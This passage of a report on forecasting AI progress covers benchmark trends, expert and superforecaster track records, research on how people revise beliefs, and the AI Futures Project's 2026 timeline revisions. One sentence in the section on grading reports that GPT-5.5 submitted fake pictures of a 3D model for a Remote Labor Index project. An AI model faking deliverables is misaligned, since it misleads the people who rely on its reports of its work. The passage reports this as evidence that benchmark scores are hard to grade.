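That date is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it seem, because the first score was based on only about six successful projects. The agent's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Starting the line at 1% would have given a November forecast of 46%, compared with 27% if it started at 5%.

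The test conditions also changed between the scores. By July the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models in that round. Some of the rise came from the better setup and the extra money, and forecasters can't assume that setups will keep improving or budgets keep growing at the same pace.

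Forecasts of scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, depended heavily on where the forecaster started the trend. At the end of 2024, a single model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score from 2% to 24%, according to the research group Epoch AI. A year later the best score was 40.7%. A forecaster who then drew a line from the 2% would have predicted 91% for September 2026, while one who started from the 24% would have predicted 55%. The actual score was 94%. The earlier starting point gave the better forecast, but at the end of 2025 a forecaster could easily have argued that the later one was more relevant.

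Faulty problems create another difficulty. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks from real projects, contain errors. If 10% of the problems were impossible, a system that scored 81% would have solved nine-tenths of the solvable ones, and its score would level off even as the system kept improving. Forecasters can allow for this by replacing 1 − *p* in the formula with *c* − *p*, where *c* is the highest achievable score, but they rarely know *c*.

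Developers can also raise a score by training for the test. Epoch AI notes that some of the developers' employees work specifically on SWE-bench results. In their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that test problems have leaked into the training data of many models, and that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

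METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring the length of tasks instead of the share solved. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best public models. Because a length has no upper limit, forecasters can use its ordinary logarithm instead of the log-odds. But METR still has to find tasks that are long enough, and it had to add new, harder ones to get the latest figures.

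### How ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 99.9%

The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 partly explains why the first scores were low. Each game has five levels. To score a completed level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the model took, and the result is squared. A model that needs three times as many actions as the person scores 11%. If it halves its actions, its score quadruples to 44%, and it scores 100% once it plays as efficiently as the person. Later levels also count for more, so a model that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck earns one-fifteenth of the points for that game. A model that scores 0.5% may therefore have made a fair amount of progress, but inefficiently.

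A low score can also reflect how the test connects the model to the game. Before release, the designers tried a "harness", software that helps a model play, which researchers had built using a few of the public games. With the harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0.0% in another. The designers concluded that scores achieved with a hand-built harness reflect its builders' cleverness as well as the model's, and left them off the official leaderboard.

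OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the question harder in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

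The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter lets the model remember its own earlier thinking, as a human player would, and ARC Prize's description of it includes no strategies for the games. The 37-point gap is still a good reason not to compare scores from different setups.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "great and impressive" but not proof of general AI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. That is a fair reading, because the test consists of small, self-contained games.

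Extending the log-odds trend in a straight line would have overestimated the best score in November. On the standard setup, the odds doubled more than eight times between March and September, and the same pace would have put the best score at about 95% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that the best score that month was 79%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the series, also rose quickly, but more slowly than that. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the test's annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

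### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to see how well people could predict such scores. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 on each question and gave probability distributions for the best results in each of the next four Junes. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

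The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt, whose group had created the test, was surprised that they expected so much. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. The forecasters had expected the odds of a correct answer to double about once in the first year, but they doubled nearly four times. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions.

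The forecasters had some excuse, because the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed and the contest's website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast without those limits, and that group considered 50.3% fairly high even for 2026.

The forecasters underestimated progress on some tests but overestimated it on another, which measured whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

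In the broader Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The participants also tried to persuade each other. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

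| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts as guides to this subject by a ratio of nearly four. Multiplying the ratios from all four rows would be wrong, though, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected.

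### The open problem that researchers expected in 2054

AI researchers made an even larger mistake about mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants who had published in leading venues, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that their median estimates were 22 years for AI to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years for it to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

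Those 27 years would have ended in 2050. When more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, the median had moved later, to about 2054, according to Todd. Twenty-one months after that, an OpenAI model seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI researchers' median forecast about their own field was about 28 years too late.

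The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, did better but was still slow. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed this panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others since 2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

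Panellists who gave high probabilities often pointed to a remark by the head of DeepMind in January 2025 that the company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of these problems. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as company talk. The problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's apparent solution came about two months after the end of that period, so the remark was useful evidence about the field even though DeepMind wasn't first.

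Mathematicians have also started using AI in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

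### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP's shorter-term forecasts have often gone out of date almost immediately. In late 2025 its experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

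That miss was less serious than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Still, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 14% for a year later.

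Something similar happened with METR's measure in the spring of 2026. Panellists predicted the longest tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

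In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The survey defined general AI as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects it to do so by 2050. Together, these answers imply a probability of about 40% by 2050. People who hear only the 2050 date may think the experts consider general AI as likely as not by then.

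Other forecasters came much closer. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. In the table, the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, which came out during the survey. The last column converts the changes to doublings of the odds.

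| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Doublings, forecast and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.5 and 0.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.2 and 3.0 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.6 and 3.1 |

The forecasters were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. They predicted 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

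Actual progress in the same year ranged from 0.7 doublings on one benchmark to 3.1 on another, so a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's pace to another. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned only that the problems looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, placed well, but its largest errors came from predicting too much progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated progress on RE-Bench, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

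### Where forecasters expected too much

The people in the 2022 tournament weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

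An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, found a similar split within AI. People on Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic measures. They seem to have underestimated how much AI would improve for a given amount of effort, rather than how much effort there would be.

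The tournament's results also suggest that choosing the right people would not have solved the problem. Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

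In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't identify whom to trust on long-term questions. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad medal may have a better feel for language models, but we learn little from that forecast about whether to believe their date for general AI.

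The earliest AI Impacts survey gives the best reason to doubt that experts always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after the release of ChatGPT and concluded that they had been "just right" overall. The survey therefore did reasonably well on a broad range of tasks, although a later survey of the same kind was off by 28 years on mathematics.

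### A lasting bias or one fast period

Readers should move forecasters' dates earlier if forecasters always underestimate AI. But if one unusually fast period surprised them, the same correction could make the dates too early when progress slows.

The number of misses exaggerates the evidence for a lasting bias. Suppose a biased group forecasts too low on 80% of AI questions, an unbiased group does so on 50%, and the forecasters are equally likely to be either. If the tournament's four misses were independent, they would raise the probability of bias to 87%. If one surprise caused all four, they would count as a single miss and raise it to only 62%.

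If we count periods instead of questions, forecasters fell short in three: 2021–22, 2022 to 2025, and 2025–26. Those misses raise the probability of bias to 80%, and the 2016 survey, which didn't fall short, lowers it to 62%. Even 62% is probably too high, because the periods overlap a little and aren't really independent.

Todd's explanation fits the idea of a fast period. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the new trend continued. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

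But progress may keep speeding up, and then even people who extend the latest trend will forecast too slow a pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, from the group behind *AI 2027*, called how much AI was speeding up AI research "very unexpected". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues are among the people least likely to underestimate AI, but they had still done so, and they moved their dates for fully automated AI research earlier, to 2027.

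A forecaster can do better than the 2021 contestants without settling the question. Extending the trend in log-odds, and giving meaningful probability to progress at twice or half that pace, would have put many of the surprising results within the expected range. It wouldn't have fixed the forecast for MATH, where there was hardly any trend to extend.

### What the scores say about useful work

A benchmark score can also rise from 1% to 90% while the systems become only a little more useful, and a forecaster who followed the score would expect general AI too soon. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for this. Benchmark designers set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by what people can do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test.

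Grading is a serious limitation because AI can't yet replace human graders. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the Remote Labor Index, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening and examining the model. Work that is hard to check tends to stay out of benchmarks, so the scores mostly measure performance on the kind of work where trial-and-error training also works best.

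Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standard they would expect of a colleague. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks. Newer models didn't close the gap in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores, met the standard for an employee.

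Revenue, however, suggests that AI systems are good at more than tests. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have revenue at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July, according to Todd. Customers don't usually keep paying this much for systems that are good only at tests, though they can be carried away by enthusiasm. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

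Mathematics is the clearest case of high test scores leading to real achievements. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, since AI solved major open problems in the same months that it topped the benchmark. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so this success is weaker evidence about management or law.

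A forecaster should therefore give more weight to a rising score when the test resembles the work that general AI would have to do. Suppose a jump from below 1% to above 60% on a set of puzzle games had a probability of 0.8 if general AI was coming within ten years and 0.5 if it wasn't, because such scores rise quickly in both cases. The jump would raise a 20% forecast of general AI within ten years to 29%. If the rise on the Remote Labor Index to 41.3% had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25 in the same two cases, it would raise the forecast from 20% to 38%, although the score is lower.

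## Research on how people revise forecasts

A forecaster who has worked out a likelihood ratio knows how far to revise a forecast. Most people revise by feel instead, and since the 1960s psychologists have been measuring how much those revisions differ from the calculated ones. They have found that people sometimes revise too little and sometimes too much, and much of the later research tries to explain when each happens.

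The findings are easier to compare with an example. Suppose an AI agent completes either 60% or 40% of ordinary office jobs, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. A striking video shows the agent finishing three jobs out of three, while a dull series of test scores shows it finishing 108 out of 200 in total.

Each success favours the better agent by a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure counts against it by the same factor, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If the developer filmed only three jobs, the video's perfect record has a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, which should take the forecaster from 50% to 77%. The test scores show a success rate of 54%, which sounds mediocre, but their likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, which should take the forecaster from 50% to 99.8%.

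### Chips, coins and urns

The psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Somebody draws 12 chips from one of the bags, and 8 are red. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically said 70 to 80%. Edwards used the term "conservatism" for this tendency to revise in the right direction but not far enough. His finding suggests that a forecaster's main risk is revising too little in response to test scores, because someone who had moved from 50% to 80% would feel they had already conceded a lot.

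Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the opposite error among researchers, who were far too confident that a result from a small sample would hold up in a second experiment. In 1992, Tversky and Dale Griffin published a single explanation for both errors. People respond to the *strength* of evidence (how extreme it looks) and don't allow enough for its *weight* (how reliable it is). For instance, they notice how warm a letter of recommendation is more than whether the writer is credible. Tversky (1990) summarises their experiments in *Decision Under Conflict*. On this explanation, the people Edwards tested revised their beliefs too little because he gave them large samples that looked only moderately extreme, and the researchers revised theirs too much because they had small samples with bigger effects.

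Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give the example of a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, although four in five seems more convincing. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how many more heads than tails there are. The 60 tosses have 4 more, which gives 97%, and the five tosses have 3 more, which gives 93%.

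Only the surplus of heads over tails counts, so the 60 tosses are the better evidence, even though 32 heads out of 60 looks far less extreme. The video and the test scores differ in the same way, on a larger scale.

Tversky also reports a study in which people predicted what they and someone they had just met would do in a series of games where each player could cooperate or betray the other. The participants were clearly overconfident about the person they had just met and slightly underconfident about themselves. A two-minute video of an AI system likewise leaves a vivid impression after brief exposure.

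Massey and Wu studied how people notice that the world has changed, a problem closer to AI forecasting. In one set-up, a computer starts by drawing balls from a bin that is 60% red. Before each draw, there is a 2% chance that it switches for good to a bin that is 60% blue. People see the balls and estimate the probability that the computer has switched bins.

After three blue balls in a row, the right answer is only 13%, because switches are rare and blue balls are common in both bins. If the bins are instead 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%, the right answer after a single blue ball is 69%. Someone who answered 40% both times would be overreacting in the first case and underreacting in the second.

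In three experiments, Massey and Wu found that people both overreacted and underreacted to signs of change. People looked mainly at the signals and neglected the system that produced them. They were most prone to overreact when change was rare and the signals were noisy, and to underreact when change was common and the signals were precise.

Companies seem to overreact to some signs of change and underreact to others. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers trying an X-ray manufacturing method and took it for a fundamental shift. It moved significant resources into the method, but the shift never came. Schwinn, an American bicycle company, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the market.

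For AI, the switch might be from slow to fast progress. Demonstration videos are noisy signals, so people who watch a lot of them will probably announce a switch too often. A series of scores on a well-made test is a more precise signal, and people may be slow to accept what the scores show when the pace has changed. However, the experiment told participants how likely a switch was, and nobody knows that probability for AI.

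### Weak and strong signals

Most experiments of the Edwards type used fairly strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler also tested much weaker evidence. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and each person estimated which deck it was. The researchers varied the likelihood ratio of a card from about 1.02 to about 20 by changing the mix of suits.

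Almost everyone revised their forecasts in the right direction. But if a card's strength is measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to those above it.

The explanation is that people can tell which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it matters, so their guesses drift towards a middling strength. The curve that best fits the results is

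$$\text{perceived strength} = 0.88 \times (\text{true strength})^{0.76}$$

The table applies this curve to a forecast of 20%, but only as an illustration, since the economists fitted the curve to card draws with even starting odds.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct new forecast | Perceived ratio | New forecast by feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20.8% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| 1.5 | 27.3% | 1.56 | 28.0% |
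| 3 | 42.9% | 2.6 | 39.1% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 5.3 | 56.8% |

The error for a single weak signal is tiny, but it adds up. Ten independent videos with a ratio of 1.05 each should raise the forecast from 20% to 29%. Someone who reacted to them one at a time would reach 38%. If the same person judged all ten as one signal with a ratio of 1.6, they would reach 29% according to the curve, which is almost exactly right. This is a reason to consider minor AI news in batches.

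By the same reasoning, someone may overreact to each test score when reading them monthly but underreact to the total when reading a year of scores in one report.

In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket hardly matters, and underreacted in the fourth, when it matters a lot. Prices in betting and financial markets followed a similar pattern. Prices of options on the American stock market moved too much when the outcome was months away, and the error disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. A forecast of general AI decades ahead resembles the early part of the game, so forecasters should expect to overreact to most of what they see.

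The theory assumes that people pay attention to the evidence and know which way it points. Some test scores are so dull that nobody reads them, so nobody overreacts to them. When people are unsure which way the evidence points, as they often are after a failed demonstration, the theory predicts that they will generally revise their forecasts too little.

What people are asked to estimate may matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people given the same information underreacted when judging the underlying state of affairs but overreacted when predicting the next outcome. If this carries over to AI, people will be too slow to decide that progress has sped up and too quick to raise their forecasts of next month's benchmark scores. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) offers a model in which people overreact when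 the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, as is usually the case with AI news.

### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Unlike the right answer in a laboratory experiment, the right probability of a coup or an election result is unknown, so researchers have to compare many forecasters over many questions. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues did this in *Small steps to accuracy* with forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015.

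Researchers studied 515 forecasters and 481 questions, mostly about world politics. The forecasters worked alone and could change their probabilities whenever they liked. On average, they made an initial forecast and one revision per question, and a revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points. The 175 superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and moved the probability by an average of 11 points per revision.

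Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves 50 times, each time measuring how the person revised forecasts in one half and how accurate they were in the other. The table divides the forecasters at the median size of revision, 19 points, and the median number of forecasts per question, 1.6. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

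| Size of revisions | How often | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Frequent | 0.292 |
| Large | Frequent | 0.374 |
| Small | Infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large | Infrequent | 0.432 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.292 corresponds to putting 62% on the right answer, and a score of 0.432 to putting 54% on it.

Smaller revisions would have made forecasters less accurate overall. Researchers tested this by recalculating each person's actual forecasts with every revision made larger or smaller. Someone who went from 25% to 45% and then to 9%, for example, would have gone to 51% and then about 4% if both revisions had been 30% larger. Shrinking everyone's revisions made their final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved accuracy by only about 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

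People who revised in small steps did so well mostly because their first forecasts were good, which left them less to correct. Their advantage was nearly three times as large on their first forecasts as on their last. People who revised often made first forecasts that were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were much better. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics.

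In about a fifth of all forecasts, people returned to a question and repeated their previous number. Those who did this more often were slightly less accurate.

An hour of training did help. It taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters randomly chosen for the training made revisions about 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to revise in small amounts. The equivalent for AI is to work out a careful prior before watching a demo video.

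These results come from questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days, so forecasters could expect answers within months and get better with practice, which nobody can do with general AI. Many of the questions also asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it didn't. On questions where something did change or timing was irrelevant, the advantage of revising in small steps was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions to be counted, so this is weak evidence either way. But it's a reason for caution, because forecasters of general AI are trying to anticipate a very large change.

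### A test for too much movement

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a forecaster is changing their mind too much without knowing the right probability. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should become more certain on average. For a probability *p*, they define

$$\text{uncertainty} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{movement} = \text{the sum of the squared changes in } p$$

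Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because the average posterior equals the prior. If a forecast changes from *p* to *q*, and *q* averages *p*, then the average movement, (*q* − *p*)², and the average fall in uncertainty both equal the average of *q*² minus *p*².

A forecast that two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it's heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16.

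A 20% forecast of general AI by some date has an uncertainty of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). A rational forecaster should expect the squares of all later changes, including the final move to 0% or 100%, to add up to 0.16 on average. A ten-point change adds 0.01, so someone who went up ten points after every exciting launch and down ten points after every disappointment would reach 0.16 in 16 changes. A one-point change adds only 0.0001, so a forecaster can make hundreds of them without reaching 0.16.

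One volatile record is weak evidence of irrationality, since a rational person sometimes gets a series of contradictory surprises. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that total movement above 2.69 would be suspicious at the usual 5% level. To exceed that, a person would have to switch 68 times between 40% and 60%. The test works much better on many forecasts at once. When it was applied to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 world events, there was 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

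That seems to contradict the simulation, which used forecasts from the same tournament and found that slightly larger revisions would have helped. This may be because people give too little weight to what they already knew. Augenblick and Rabin show that such people move their forecasts too much, which would make them look volatile in the movement test, and still end up less certain than they should be. Atanasov and colleagues also ran the movement test and found that people who revised in small steps came close to the rational standard, while people who revised in large steps moved far too much.

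The test needs probabilities, not forecasts such as "general AI in 2035", because dates have no fixed scale and a rational person could move a predicted date back and forth by decades. Forecasters who want others to be able to check them should therefore publish the probability of general AI by a fixed date.

### When a forecast should drift

A forecast sometimes keeps moving in one direction because the forecaster is slow to accept the evidence, but a rational forecast can also move this way.

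Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within ten years and is equally likely to happen at any time in that period. If it hasn't happened after one year, the forecast should fall to about 18%. After five years it should be 11%, and after nine years 2%. At the start, the forecaster can be 98% sure that the forecast will be lower a year later. The 2% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises to 100% balances that likely small decline.

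Forecasts without a deadline can also drift. Someone who is 80% sure that a candidate will win an election should expect most of the news before the vote to favour that candidate.

Carlsmith accepts all this in his essay on predictable updating, but he mainly warns against expecting a forecast to move in one direction without a large enough chance of it moving the other way. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance, and is 90% sure of giving it 25% next year, should raise the forecast today. Even if the forecast fell to zero in the remaining cases, next year's average would be 22.5%.

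An outsider who sees only that a forecast has risen steadily can't tell whether the rise was justified. The best check is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. This is difficult with AI forecasts, because one year of fast progress can push dozens of them in the same direction.

### Whether language models revise like people

Some forecasters now use language models to process the news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) matched 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news stories that appeared while people were discussing each question, which gave 1,613 pairs. Each language model made one forecast without the news and another with it, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

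The models generally revised their forecasts too little or inconsistently. Their revisions matched the crowd's in direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 22 to 35% of cases, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When the researchers asked only for the direction, without any probabilities, the best model scored nearly 49%. Including all the earlier news made the two larger models worse, and giving the models the crowd's forecast didn't help.

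These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because the researchers tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method may also have made the models look worse than they were, since they gave their probabilities on a scale of 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a shift of two or three percentage points. The crowd isn't always right either, and its forecast may have moved for reasons that weren't in the chosen story. Still, anyone who uses a model to forecast can run the same check by asking it for a forecast before and after showing it a piece of news.

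### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecast revisions and the reasons for them. It made three between April and November 2026, and all three moved its predicted dates earlier.

| Revision | Milestone | Earlier forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
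| August | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The dates for Automated Coder are medians. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. The November dates are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

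*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model so impressive. The research on strength and weight is a reason to trust this cut less than the new doubling times, because it is closer to a reaction to a striking demonstration, while they rest on a series of measurements.

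The August revision was much smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic's staff had estimated that speed-up at 4 times, but Kokotajlo used 2, partly because employees may exaggerate. Kokotajlo expected the gain above normal speed to double every 5 months until programmers were 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, and the group became somewhat more confident.

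Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Even Kokotajlo, who had made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%. The authors now also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

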